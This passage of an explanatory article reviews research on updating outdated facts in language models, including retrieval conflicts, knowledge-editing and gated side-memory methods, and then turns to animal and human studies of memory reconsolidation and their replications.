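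With a neutral label on the document and no instruction to follow it, outdated documents overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These higher rates partly reflect obedience to the instruction. But an operator who wants corrections to take effect has good reason to give that instruction, and it will apply to every old document the search returns. Stronger models have the same problem. One outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5. The open models followed documents with current information in 97% to 100% of trials.

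Dates alone do little to help models recognize that a document is out of date. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document twice and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the document was valid on one date and superseded on the other. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave this information and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

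A correction should probably record that the old fact is no longer true, as well as the new fact. A 2024 article that names Lind as chief executive doesn't show whether she still holds the post, but a note that she left in August 2026 does. Ranking recent documents higher is a weaker remedy. In tests with one current and two outdated documents, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, and wrong dates could make it favour the outdated documents.

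### When the model keeps its own answer

Even a single, current passage may fail to change the answer. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset mostly about films, books and the people who made them. Each prompt included one sentence that contradicted the dataset's answer, for example by naming the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often the models adopted the answer in that sentence.

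| Model | Sentence placed before the question | Sentence supplied after the model had answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Models nearly always gave the supplied answer when the sentence stating it came before the question. They did so less often when the conversation already contained their own answer, especially for well-known subjects. In that condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the supplied answer for 95.3% of the most obscure third of subjects and 71.7% of the most popular third. DeepSeek V3's figure in this condition is low partly because a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. For Norvia, it would be safer to retrieve the press release before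 the first answer than to wait until the user objects to "Ada Lind".

Instructions had the largest effect. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models adopted the supplied answer every time they were instructed to use only the document. When instructed to use their own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored the document. A general instruction to be sceptical of supplied text, which an operator might add to guard against false documents, could therefore stop corrections from working too.

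These rates may be too optimistic for a fact like Norvia's. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the PopQA questions correctly, so the sentence often had no correct answer to replace. The answers to PopQA questions also rarely change over time. Augenstein reports that supplied text persuades models less easily when a fact can change, and that changeability predicts this better than a subject's popularity does (correlations of −0.27 and −0.10). The relationship is modest, but changeable facts are the ones that most need text corrections.

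The wording of the supplied text also matters. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, though how much more varied between model families. For the founders and headquarters of companies, the models gave the memorized answer only 7% of the time on average, partly because the smaller ones had never learned those facts.

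Rephrasing the question had a surprisingly large effect. For Qwen3 14B, replacing the plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues also expanded the single false statement into a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. Every model then used the supplied answer more often, by a median of 19 points. Adding unrelated prose of similar length helped some models and hurt others, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. A short article about Berg's appointment is therefore likely to work better than the bare statement that Berg is chief executive.

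### Questions that need several facts

Answering "Where was Norvia's chief executive born?" requires two facts, and the store may hold either or both. Suppose it also contains a corrected birthplace for Tom Berg. The question doesn't mention Berg, so a search may well miss that statement. The system has to identify Norvia's chief executive before it can search for that person's birthplace.

MQuAKE is a test made of such questions. In *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Guo, Sun and colleagues describe each question as a chain of facts, (s₁, r₁, o₁), (s₂, r₂, o₂) and so on, where s is a subject, r a relation and o an object. Each object is the subject of the next fact, so changing one object changes everything after it. If Berg replaces Lind, the second fact has to be about Berg's birthplace. The paper uses a version called MQuAKE-CF, in which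 the corrections are deliberately false and the chains have up to four facts.

MeLLo, a method from 2023, splits the question into parts and handles them one at a time. The model writes the sub-question "Who is the chief executive of Norvia?" and answers "Ada Lind" from its weights. A retriever finds the closest statement in the store, and the model checks whether it conflicts with that answer. It does, so "Tom Berg" replaces "Ada Lind", and the next sub-question is "Where was Tom Berg born?"

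An early mistake in the chain makes the later steps wrong too. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the home country of the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The model answers the first sub-question with "Mozart". The closest statement in the store is about the author of *The Little Prince*, and the system wrongly treats it as contradicting that answer. It replaces Mozart with Saint-Exupéry, so the next sub-question is about Saint-Exupéry's home country, and the system answers "France".

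If each step succeeds with probability p and the errors are independent, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Three lookups at 90% each therefore all succeed 73% of the time (0.9³ = 0.729), and four do 66% of the time.

Guo and colleagues' method, Tree of Editing, explores several chains of sub-questions and answers at once. At each step, the model generates up to three sub-questions and answers them, and a retriever finds the closest stored correction for each. A small separate model, called the observer, compares the correction with the model's answer. The correction replaces the answer unless the observer classifies the two as unrelated. The system scores each sub-question for relevance and usefulness, continues from the best two, and stops when it has enough complete chains. The final answer comes from the chain with the highest average score.

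If two chains each had a 73% chance of success and were independent, at least one would give the right answer 93% of the time. But the chains share a model, a retriever and a store, so they tend to fail together, and the system still has to pick the right answer. On MQuAKE-CF with Llama 3 8B, Tree of Editing answered 53.1% of questions correctly and MeLLo 30.4%. With GPT-4o, the scores were 60.8% and 45.3%. Rewording the questions cut Tree of Editing's score with Llama 3 8B to 27.9%.

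Much of the improvement comes from the observer, which judged conflicts correctly 92.0% of the time and took 0.09 seconds. When Llama 3 8B replaced it, accuracy at judging conflicts fell to 78.5%, the time rose to 4.25 seconds, and the share of correct final answers fell from 53.1% to 38.1%. By the pⁿ formula, three judgments in a row would all be correct 78% of the time with the observer and 48% with Llama. On one GPU, searching through several chains takes two to three times as long as using a single chain, but spreading the branches over four GPUs removes most of the delay.

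### Correcting the store itself

All these methods depend on what the store contains, and adding the press release about Berg doesn't remove the articles about Lind. Most retrieval research tries to handle old passages when a question arrives. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ERASE, a method that instead revises the store whenever a new document comes in. ERASE stores short factual statements, each with the dates on which the system learned that it was true or false.

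When the press release arrives, ERASE retrieves the stored statements most similar to it. A language model classifies each one as supported, contradicted or unaffected by the release. "Norvia builds ship engines" is unaffected. "Ada Lind is the chief executive of Norvia" is now false, and so is "Ada Lind, as head of Norvia, chairs its safety committee" if the chief executive always chairs that committee. For each contradicted statement, the model tries to write a true replacement, here with Berg's name. If it can't, ERASE keeps the old statement and marks it as false from that date. Finally, the model extracts any new facts from the release and adds them. The recorded dates are the kind of information that helped the larger models in Ahmed and colleagues' test.

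Li and colleagues tested ERASE on a stream of 1,149 news articles and on 100 simulated conversations in which the speakers' lives changed. On the news questions and on conversations that stated every change directly, it generally scored higher than ordinary retrieval, by 6 to 10 percentage points with Llama 3 8B. Only part of this gain came from revising the store, since replacing passages with short statements also helped. On conversation questions about facts that had changed once, Llama 3 8B scored 57.8% with ordinary passages, 62.6% with unrevised short statements, and 65.3% with ERASE. For facts that had never changed, ERASE did slightly worse than ordinary retrieval (82.0% against 84.4%), because turning passages into short statements can lose or distort information.

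ERASE gained almost nothing when a change had unstated consequences. For example, if Bob says he has moved to another company, the store should also stop listing Jane as his colleague. On conversations with changes like this, Llama 3 8B scored 26.5% with ERASE and 26.4% with unrevised short statements. The retriever often failed to find the statements that the change affected, the same weakness Li and Goyal found in answering indirect questions. A language model that edits the store can also introduce errors, which later edits may build on.

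Maintaining the store also takes computation. In the conversation tests with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, adding a document took about 42,000 tokens of processing, compared with 1,700 for answering a question. That is reasonable for a store that receives many more questions than documents, but much less so for one that takes in a constant stream of news and answers few questions.

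## How do adapters and side memories apply a correction only when it is needed?

Unlike retrieved text, a side memory usually changes the model's computation directly, and only when its gate finds a match. Otherwise the model computes exactly what it would without the memory. Designs differ in what the gate compares and in what happens after a match.

### SERAC: a classifier and a second model

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced SERAC, which never looks inside the original model. It adds a list of corrections in plain text, a small network called the scope classifier, and a second, smaller language model. For Norvia, the list would contain "Who is the chief executive of Norvia? Tom Berg". When a question x arrives, the classifier estimates for each stored correction z the probability g(z, x) that z affects the answer. If z* is the correction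 with the highest probability, the system's answer is

h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise,

where f is the original model and h is the second model, which reads the correction and the question together.

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on questions that need some reasoning, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" after a correction about who leads the UK. SERAC answered 91.3% of the affected questions correctly when its second model used the retrieved correction, and 27.8% when the original model used it instead. The original model was T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. Current models follow supplied text far better, so the second model matters less today.

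The gate caused most of SERAC's remaining errors. It recognized 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of the harder questions that a correction affected. When given the right correction, the second model answered 98.7% of those harder questions correctly. The gate rejected 99.6% of random unrelated questions and 96.7% of unrelated questions that resembled a correction. On a fact-checking task, however, it rejected only 70.6% of the claims that merely resembled a correction. Many of these differed from the correction in a single number, such as 105,000 deaths versus 111,000.

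SERAC's corrections can't overwrite one another, because it stores each one as a separate entry. But whenever the gate matches an input to a stored correction, a small model answers instead of the large one.

### GRACE: stored keys and a matching radius

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) leaves the original model's weights unchanged and attaches a table to one of the model's layers. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the internal activity that entered the layer when the model read the question whose answer is being corrected. GRACE finds the value by 100 steps of gradient descent. If the activity for a new question lies within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE replaces the layer's output at the last token of the prompt with the stored value, and the later layers turn that value into the corrected answer.

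Suppose keys are points on a line, new entries have a radius of 1, and the Norvia correction is at 0. A second correction arrives at 1.5, so the two ranges would overlap. If its answer is also "Tom Berg", GRACE widens the existing radius to 2 and adds no entry. If the answer is different, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys. In a test with 1,000 corrections from ZsRE, this merging left 137 entries. When the corrections were sentences in biographies, nearly every answer was unique, and 1,392 corrections needed 1,341 entries.

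A larger starting radius catches more rewordings but also more unrelated questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, found that after 1,000 corrections to Llama 2 7B, GRACE scored 93% on the corrected questions, 100% on unrelated ones and 8% on reworded ones. Even after a single correction, it scored only 36% on reworded questions, so crowding in the table can't be the main cause of these low scores. Wang and colleagues argue that GRACE memorizes a question without capturing its meaning. For example, "Who runs Norvia these days?" ends in different words from the original question, so the activity at its last token may be far from the stored key.

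### WISE: a copied layer with a router

WISE stores corrections in a copy of W, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, taken from the later part of the network. Training changes the copy, W′, and leaves W alone. For a question that produces the key k, the gate, which Wang and colleagues call a router, measures

‖W′k − Wk‖,

the size of the difference between the two outputs. This is the quantity that made ROME affect other subjects. WISE uses it to decide which matrix to apply: the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold, and the original otherwise. A small side effect therefore disappears completely. During training, an extra term pushes the difference up for corrected questions and down for unrelated ones.

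The threshold is the smallest difference that any correction has produced so far, so it can only fall. A single correction that produces a small difference makes the gate easier to open for every question. This did no visible harm in Wang and colleagues' test, where the score on unrelated questions was still 100% after 1,000 corrections.

Corrections can still overwrite one another inside the copy. WISE therefore divides them into groups and trains a separate copy for each, allowing only a random fraction ρ of the entries to change. Any two groups share about ρ² of the entries, which is 4% if ρ is 0.2. WISE then merges the copies into one. This limits forgetting, but WISE's score on corrected questions still fell from 98% after one correction to 77% after a thousand.

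### MEMOIR: sparse masks over an added layer

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) also adds a matrix, M, beside W, but each correction changes only some of M's columns. M starts at zero. For each correction, MEMOIR averages the key over all the question's tokens, finds the largest entries in that average, and passes their positions through a fixed shuffle to select which columns to change. The shuffle steers changes away from the entries that matter most to the model. Similar questions produce similar selections, called masks, so a mask can also be used to recognize questions similar to a corrected one.

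When a question arrives, MEMOIR finds the stored mask that overlaps most with the question's own. If the overlap reaches a threshold, the layer's output is

Wk + M(m ⊙ k),

where m is the stored mask, a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies it by k entry by entry. Using the stored mask gives "Who runs Norvia these days?" the same columns that the original correction changed. If the overlap is too small, the output is just Wk.

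On Llama 3 8B, each mask selects 4,096 of 14,336 columns. Two random masks would share about 1,170 columns, so corrections still overlap considerably. The table shows scores from Wang and colleagues' own tests after 1,000 corrections from ZsRE.

| Method | Corrected questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| WISE | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 94% | 85% | 100% |
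| MEMOIR without matching | 94% | 77% | 68% |
| AlphaEdit (changes the base weights) | 84% | 77% | 56% |

When Wang and colleagues removed the matching step, every question used the columns that its own mask selected. The score on corrected questions stayed the same, but the score on unrelated questions fell by 32 points, most of the way to AlphaEdit's. Keeping corrections in a separate matrix therefore did little to protect other answers unless the gate could switch that matrix off.

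### Low-rank adapters and a separate memory model

A gate can also switch a low-rank adapter on or off. The adapter is the pair of thin matrices that low-rank fine-tuning produces. If the matrices are B and A, the layer's output becomes Wk + s·BAk, where the gate sets s to 1 on a match and 0 otherwise. The adapter takes much less storage than a full copy of W, but it needs an equally accurate gate.

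*MeMo* (2026) puts new knowledge in a separate memory model and leaves the main model unchanged. The method doesn't need the main model's weights or output probabilities, so an operator could use it with a commercial model. The compute needed to consult the memory doesn't grow with the number of documents it has learned from. The three benchmarks in *MeMo* test how well a system answers questions about documents, which is easier than replacing an answer that the main model already gives.

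### Why a fairly accurate gate can do more harm than good

Most questions have nothing to do with any correction, so even a low error rate on them produces many false activations. In an invented example, users ask a million questions, 1,000 of which concern corrected facts. The gate activates a correction for 95% of these and for 1% of the rest. Fifty questions then get the old answer, and 9,990 unrelated questions trigger a correction that doesn't apply. Only 950 of the 10,940 activations are right, less than 9%.

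If every false activation spoils an answer, this system gives 10,040 wrong answers, compared with 1,000 if it made no corrections. To break even, the gate could fire wrongly on at most 950 of the 999,000 unrelated questions, or about one in a thousand. The problem would be easy to miss in a test with 1,000 questions that need a correction and 1,000 that don't, because the same gate would activate correctly 950 times and wrongly only 10 times.

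A stricter threshold reduces false activations but leaves more outdated answers uncorrected. The right balance depends on how much harm a false activation does. In SERAC, a false activation usually produced a wrong answer, because the second model answered only 12% of random unrelated questions correctly, and 4% of unrelated questions that resembled a correction. In WISE, the copied matrix began as the original one, so the model's original answer may survive a false activation. The error rate also varies with what users ask. SERAC's gate fired wrongly on 0.4% of the random questions and 3.3% of the similar ones, so an operator would need a sample of real questions to estimate the harm.

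### A test that couldn't reward a better gate

In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) tried to build a better gate and came to question the benchmarks used to test it. Singh's system, INLAY, keeps the model frozen and stores each correction as a table row containing a vector for the question and the tokens of the answer. When the gate opens, INLAY raises the score of each answer token in turn until the model produces it.

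The original gate lowered accuracy on MQuAKE-CF, the dataset of multi-step questions, by up to 15.9 percentage points. Raising its confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed nothing, because even its wrong matches scored above 0.97. Singh then trained a router that uses the gap between the best match's score and the others, since a score of 0.99 is weak evidence of a match when four unrelated corrections score 0.98. The router improved accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the test conditions.

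Singh ran every possible action on 1,689 questions from three datasets to find out how much further a router could improve. The system could recite the stored answer, let the model reason over retrieved evidence, or abstain and let the model answer unaided. A perfect router that always chose the best action scored 78.74%, and so did a fixed rule that always used the correction. Abstaining worked for only 19 questions, and another action worked for each of those too. All the questions were about corrected facts, so the model's own answer was almost always the outdated one. The router had gained 15.9 points by undoing the damage from the faulty gate, and the fixed rule undid that damage equally well without training.

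Singh then deleted the relevant correction for about half of the questions, so abstaining became the right choice for those questions. A perfect router then beat the fixed rule by 4.2 points. This confirms the explanation, but questions whose corrections were deleted are a poor substitute for the unrelated questions that users ask.

Singh goes too far in concluding that current benchmarks can't measure the gate's decision at all. CounterFact includes questions about neighbouring subjects whose answers should stay the same, and these penalize false activations. In Singh's results with GPT-J, INLAY scored only about 83% on them. The criticism does apply to tests that score a gate only on questions about corrected facts.

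INLAY also showed how a gate can stop multi-step reasoning partway. Its first procedure for multi-step questions stopped whenever a step had no matching correction. Since most of these questions mix corrected and uncorrected facts, its accuracy was 5%. Accuracy rose to 47.5% when Singh let the model answer the unmatched steps from its own weights.

Singh also tested whether weight editing breaks down under repeated edits. With GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, ROME had lost all its earlier corrections by the 25th edit, and its score on unrelated questions had fallen to zero. MEMIT kept perfect scores on GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint, so Singh withdrew an earlier claim that weight editors in general are unstable. But in Wang and colleagues' tests of MEMOIR and its rivals, MEMIT's score on corrected questions with Llama 3 8B fell from 99% after one correction to 3% after 100.

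### Conditional memory: a lookup inside the model

Some recent models have a built-in conditional memory, a large table of learned vectors indexed by short sequences of tokens, called n-grams. At each token, the model looks up the n-grams that end there and mixes their vectors into its computation, so a vector is used only when its n-gram matches the text. DeepSeek introduced one version, Engram, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use related designs. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, the table accounts for 31.4 billion of the model's 68.5 billion parameters.

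If each word is one token, a model reading "the chief executive of Norvia" looks up the vectors for "of Norvia", "executive of Norvia" and "chief executive of Norvia" when it reaches the company's name. When it reads "Who runs Norvia?", it looks up those for "runs Norvia" and "Who runs Norvia" instead. A correction therefore has to change several vectors, some of which the model may also use for other questions.

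*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes corrections into such a table. The model first generates four rewordings of the request, mainly by varying the words before the subject's name. EngramEdit then searches for a single vector, δ, that, when added to the memory's output at "Norvia", makes the model answer "Tom Berg" in every wording. As in ROME, a penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Norvia is a".

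The next step divides δ among the n-gram vectors. In a matrix A, each row stands for a wording and each column for an n-gram, with a 1 wherever the wording uses the n-gram. B has the desired change δ for each wording as its rows, and U has the unknown changes to the n-gram vectors, uⱼ, as its rows. EngramEdit minimizes

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²,

and the solution is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB,

where Λ has the penalties λⱼ on its diagonal. This is the same kind of least-squares problem that MEMIT solves. Solving for all the wordings and corrections in a batch at once gives each shared vector a single compromise change.

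The penalties are larger for short or common n-grams, because they appear in more unrelated text. With Cai and colleagues' settings, an n-gram that doesn't appear in their sample of Wikipedia has a penalty of 0.41 if it has two tokens, 0.11 if it has three and 0.06 if it has four. If a single wording contains one such n-gram of each length, the two-token vector supplies 8% of the desired change δ, the three-token vector 31% and the four-token vector 57%. Together they supply 97% of δ, most of it through the four-token n-gram, which other questions are least likely to contain.

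### How well EngramEdit works

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 corrections to LongCat-Flash-Lite from each of two datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE. On CounterFact, the model preferred the new answer for 99.5% of the corrected questions and 97.0% of the reworded ones. Its score on questions about other subjects fell from 86.8% before editing to 85.2% afterward. On ZsRE, it scored 97.3% on corrected questions and 93.7% on reworded ones. The CounterFact test only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, and the ZsRE test uses teacher forcing, so users would probably see lower success rates.

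Without the generated rewordings, the score on reworded CounterFact questions was much lower, at 75.0%. Even with them, about 2% of the reworded test questions used none of the vectors changed for their own fact, and these questions accounted for half of the failures. A question that never names Norvia would probably fail in the same way.

The unrelated questions in both datasets don't test whether answers about other attributes of a corrected subject stay the same. For example, to answer "Where are the headquarters of Norvia?", the model looks up the vector for "of Norvia", which the correction has changed. The penalty on "Norvia is a" should help preserve such answers, but these results don't measure how much.

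On MQuAKE, Cai and colleagues had the edited model reason step by step before answering. It answered 36.9% of two-step questions correctly, 20.1% of three-step questions and 15.1% of four-step questions. Overall accuracy was nearly three times that of the best rival method. It was still low, even though a case counted as correct if the model correctly answered any one of several wordings. When the model had to answer directly, it got only 9.5% of the two-step questions right. Cai and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because the intermediate steps contain the n-grams that retrieve the changed vectors.

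EngramEdit has features of both correcting a fact in storage and correcting it when it is used. The table is part of the trained model, but a changed vector has an effect only when its n-gram appears. Cai and colleagues' implementation left the original table unchanged and stored the changes as separate vectors, which makes EngramEdit a side memory whose gate is an exact token match. Adding the same numbers to the table itself would have been a storage-time correction, and some corrections would then have affected unrelated n-grams, because different n-grams share table entries to save space.

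### When does a correction reach the next step?

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) studied why some corrections carry over to questions that depend on them. Niu trained four small models from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities. The first was an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, and the second passed its input through the same few layers four times. The other two were versions of these designs with an added shared memory that the model read three times while processing a question.

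Niu then changed one fact in each model, as if replacing Lind with Berg, and asked two-step questions like "Where did Norvia's chief executive study?" Niu counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that changed the direct answer. In the models with a memory, the correction carried over to 71–96% of the two-step questions, depending on the design and the training run. In the looped model without a memory, it carried over to 4–30%, and in the ordinary model to at most 3%.

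Niu attributes the difference to the memory being addressable, meaning that each fact has an identifiable location that an editor can change and that later computation reads again. In the looped model with a memory, each fact tested had the same main location whether the model needed it for a direct question or for the second step of a longer one. Changing that location could also disturb other facts stored there. Between 5% and 50% of them changed, with more damage to facts whose internal representation resembled that of the edited fact.

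Niu's study used artificial data, small models and five training runs per design, and it had to edit different kinds of layers in the models with and without a memory. Large language models may behave differently. Still, the memory in these models was part of the trained weights, so a correction doesn't have to be outside the weights to carry over. WISE and MEMOIR both put their corrections in a single layer, which each token passes through once. If the model has to answer a two-step question without writing out its reasoning, only the layers after that one can work out the right university from Tom Berg.

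## What has research on memory reconsolidation found?

Memory researchers have long disagreed about whether the brain can rewrite an old memory, as a weight edit tries to rewrite a stored fact. The traditional view is that it can't, because a memory is fragile only for the first few hours, until consolidation stabilizes it. Consolidation requires the brain to make new proteins. Drugs that block protein production can prevent a new memory from lasting if the animal receives them during those hours, but they have little effect later.

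In 1968, Misanin, Miller and Lewis found an exception. *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes their experiment, in which rats learned to expect a foot shock after a burst of white noise. Passing a strong electric current through a rat's brain disrupted the memory right after training, but not a day later. However, if the rats heard the noise again just before the current on the second day, they lost the memory. The researchers called this "cue dependent amnesia".

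The finding attracted little attention until 2000, when Nader, Schafe and LeDoux produced a similar result with a drug. Bellfy and Kwapis (2020) describe the experiment in *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*. Rats learned that a tone predicted a foot shock. A day later, they heard the tone without a shock in an unfamiliar place. The researchers immediately infused either anisomycin, which blocks protein production, or an inactive solution into the basolateral amygdala, a brain region essential for fear memory. The next day, they played the tone again and measured how long the rats froze. Anisomycin reduced the fear only in rats that had heard the tone just before the infusion.

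Many researchers took this as evidence of reconsolidation and concluded that a recalled memory needs new proteins to restabilize, just as a new memory does. They have since reported similar effects in honeybees, snails, crabs, chickens and other species.

Bellfy and Kwapis also found signs of reconsolidation in a task without shocks. Mice explored a box containing two identical objects, and the next day the researchers moved one of them. Injecting anisomycin into the hippocampus after the second session impaired memory for both the original locations and the new one. If the mice had stored the move as a separate memory, the drug should have affected only the new location. The two sessions also activated many of the same neurons, which suggests the mice were changing an existing memory.

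### How an extinguished fear returns

Repeating the tone without a shock is also the standard way to reduce a learned fear. The rat gradually stops freezing, which is called extinction, and exposure therapy for phobias relies on the same principle. Extinction seems to create a new memory that the tone is safe, which competes with the original fear memory. The fear can then return in three ways.

- In spontaneous recovery, it returns because time has passed.
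- In renewal, it returns when the animal leaves the setting where extinction took place, for example by going back to the place where it learned the fear.
- In reinstatement, the animal receives a few shocks without the tone and then fears the tone again.

In each of these cases, the animal has no further chance to learn that the tone predicts a shock, so some of the original memory must have survived. But Bellfy and Kwapis point out that the fear usually returns only in part, and that extinction seems to weaken the connections between neurons that support it. They think extinction probably changes some of the original memory as well as adding a new one.

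### Extinction after a reminder

In 2009, Monfils and colleagues reminded rats of the shock by playing the tone once without it, then gave them extinction training. When the training took place within six hours of this reminder, the fear did not return after a month, in a new setting or after unexpected shocks. When it took place later, the fear returned in all three tests. The researchers argued that the reminder had made the fear memory unstable, so learning that the tone was safe changed that memory instead of forming a competing one.

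This procedure needed no drug, which made it attractive for treating people. Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2010), in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, tried it on human volunteers. On the first day, participants saw two coloured squares. A mild shock to the wrist followed one of them 38% of the time and never followed the other. Skin conductance rises with sweating, and the researchers measured fear as the difference in participants' skin conductance between the two squares.

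On the second day, all participants had extinction training. Twenty had seen the shock square once, ten minutes earlier, 23 had seen it six hours earlier, and 22 had no reminder. On the third day, fear returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the ten-minute group. In a second experiment with 18 people, two squares predicted the shock and participants saw a reminder of only one. After unexpected shocks, fear returned only for the square they had not been reminded of.

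Schiller and colleagues tested for reinstatement about a year after the first experiment and again found no return of fear in the ten-minute group. But they had located only 19 of the 65 participants. Eight were from the ten-minute group, and the other two groups had to be combined to make a comparison group of eleven. The interaction between group and time was only marginally significant, even with a one-tailed test, so the original data gave little support to the claim that the effect lasted a year.

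The reminder also shows the square without a shock, just as every ordinary extinction trial does, so the procedure differs from extinction only in the ten-minute break after the first trial. If the theory is right, that break determines whether the brain changes an old memory or forms a new one.

### When should a reminder destabilize a memory?

Even supporters of the theory don't expect every reminder to make a memory unstable, and they have proposed several limits, called boundary conditions. Older and stronger memories seem to resist change. Haubrich, Bernabo and Nader (2020), in *Noradrenergic projections from the locus coeruleus to the amygdala*, investigated in rats why strong fear memories resist. Intense training activates a system that releases noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal, into the amygdala. When the researchers prevented this during training, the memories could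 later become unstable after a reminder.

The length of the reminder matters because a long one causes extinction, in which the animal learns that the tone is safe. A drug that blocks protein production may then weaken this new memory instead of the old fear. *How Fear Memory is Updated* describes an experiment in which anisomycin, one such drug, blocked the extinction memory when given in the rat hippocampus. The review attributes the field's conflicting anisomycin results to differences in procedures, brain regions and investigators.

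Researchers have given the most attention to prediction error, the gap between what a memory leads an animal or person to expect and what happens. If reconsolidation serves to update memories, a reminder that contains nothing new should leave them unchanged. Bellfy and Kwapis cite a 2007 experiment by Rossato and colleagues in which rodents explored objects A and B, then a day later explored either the same pair or B with a new object. Anisomycin after the second session disrupted the original memory only if the session had included the new object. The reminder in Nader's experiment also differed from what the animals had learned to expect, because they heard the tone in a new place and no shock followed.

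Too much surprise may also prevent the effect, according to a study of people by Sevenster and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. In training, participants received a shock after every second showing of a picture. The next day, the researchers reminded them of the training by showing the picture one, two or four times without a shock. Participants who had learned the pattern would expect no shock after the first showing but would be surprised when none followed the second. Right after the reminder, everyone took propranolol, a blood-pressure drug that is safer for people than anisomycin. The drug greatly reduced fear the following day in people who had seen the picture twice during the reminder, but not in those who had seen it once or four times.

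Seeing four pictures did not extinguish the fear either. Memory researchers call this in-between state "limbo", because neither reconsolidation nor extinction seems to be under way. If they are right, a successful reminder has to contain the right amount of new information, which depends on what the person learned before.

In rats, prediction error doesn't clearly matter for extinction after a reminder. *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* reports a first experiment in which the expected benefit of the reminder didn't appear. In a second, some rats received the usual shock with the reminder, so there was no prediction error. The procedure had the same effect on later relearning of the fear whether or not the reminder included the shock.

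### Repeating the human fear experiments

In *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (2020), Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues repeated the two most important conditions of Schiller's first experiment, extinction ten minutes after a reminder and extinction with no reminder. They used the same coloured squares and shock rate, and registered their methods and analyses in advance. They recruited 246 people and analysed 124, half in each condition. This sample gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in earlier human studies.

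The table shows the difference in skin conductance between the two squares, adjusted for how strongly each person responded to the shocks themselves.

| Stage | With reminder | Without reminder |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| End of extinction | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Start of the next day | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| End of a second extinction session | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| After four unexpected shocks | 0.27 | 0.24 |

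Fear returned in both groups on the third day, and again after unexpected shocks. Fear increased slightly more overnight with the reminder, by 0.17 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from these results, the 95% confidence interval excludes any benefit of the reminder larger than about 0.2 standard deviations, whereas the original experiment found a benefit of 0.73. A small benefit is still possible, but one of the original size is very unlikely under these conditions.

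The replication also uncovered a problem with how the original paper reported its exclusions. Schiller and colleagues had excluded people who failed to learn or extinguish the fear. When Chalkia and colleagues applied the published criteria, they had to exclude far more people than the paper reported. They asked the original researchers, who supplied corrected criteria in 2017 and disclosed in a 2018 addendum that the sample had contained 126 people, not 71, and that the experimenters had judged individual participants' responses during data collection and analysis. These decisions didn't match even the corrected criteria, since three people in the original analysis failed them and nine whom the experimenters had excluded met them.

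Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) reanalysed the original data in a separate report and found that the benefit of the reminder depended heavily on these exclusions. In the second experiment, the experimenters had excluded 52 of 70 people. Deciding case by case whom to exclude after seeing some of the data can create an unintended difference between groups.

This training probably made many exclusions unavoidable. In the replication, 82 people failed the criteria for learning the fear, perhaps because a shock followed only six of the 16 presentations of the square. Even if the reminder helps only people who learn unusually well from sparse information, the replication should have found an effect, because it selected participants using criteria similar to the original study's.

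*Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* describes a replication of the second experiment that measured skin conductance in 68 people and pupil size in 66. Fear returned equally to the reminded and unreminded squares on both measures. Applying the original exclusion criteria left 22 people for skin conductance and 50 for pupil size. The researchers also point out that Schiller and colleagues never directly compared the two squares. The original study found a significant return of fear to one square but not the other, which does not show that the responses to the two differed significantly.

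### Conflicting results in the wider literature

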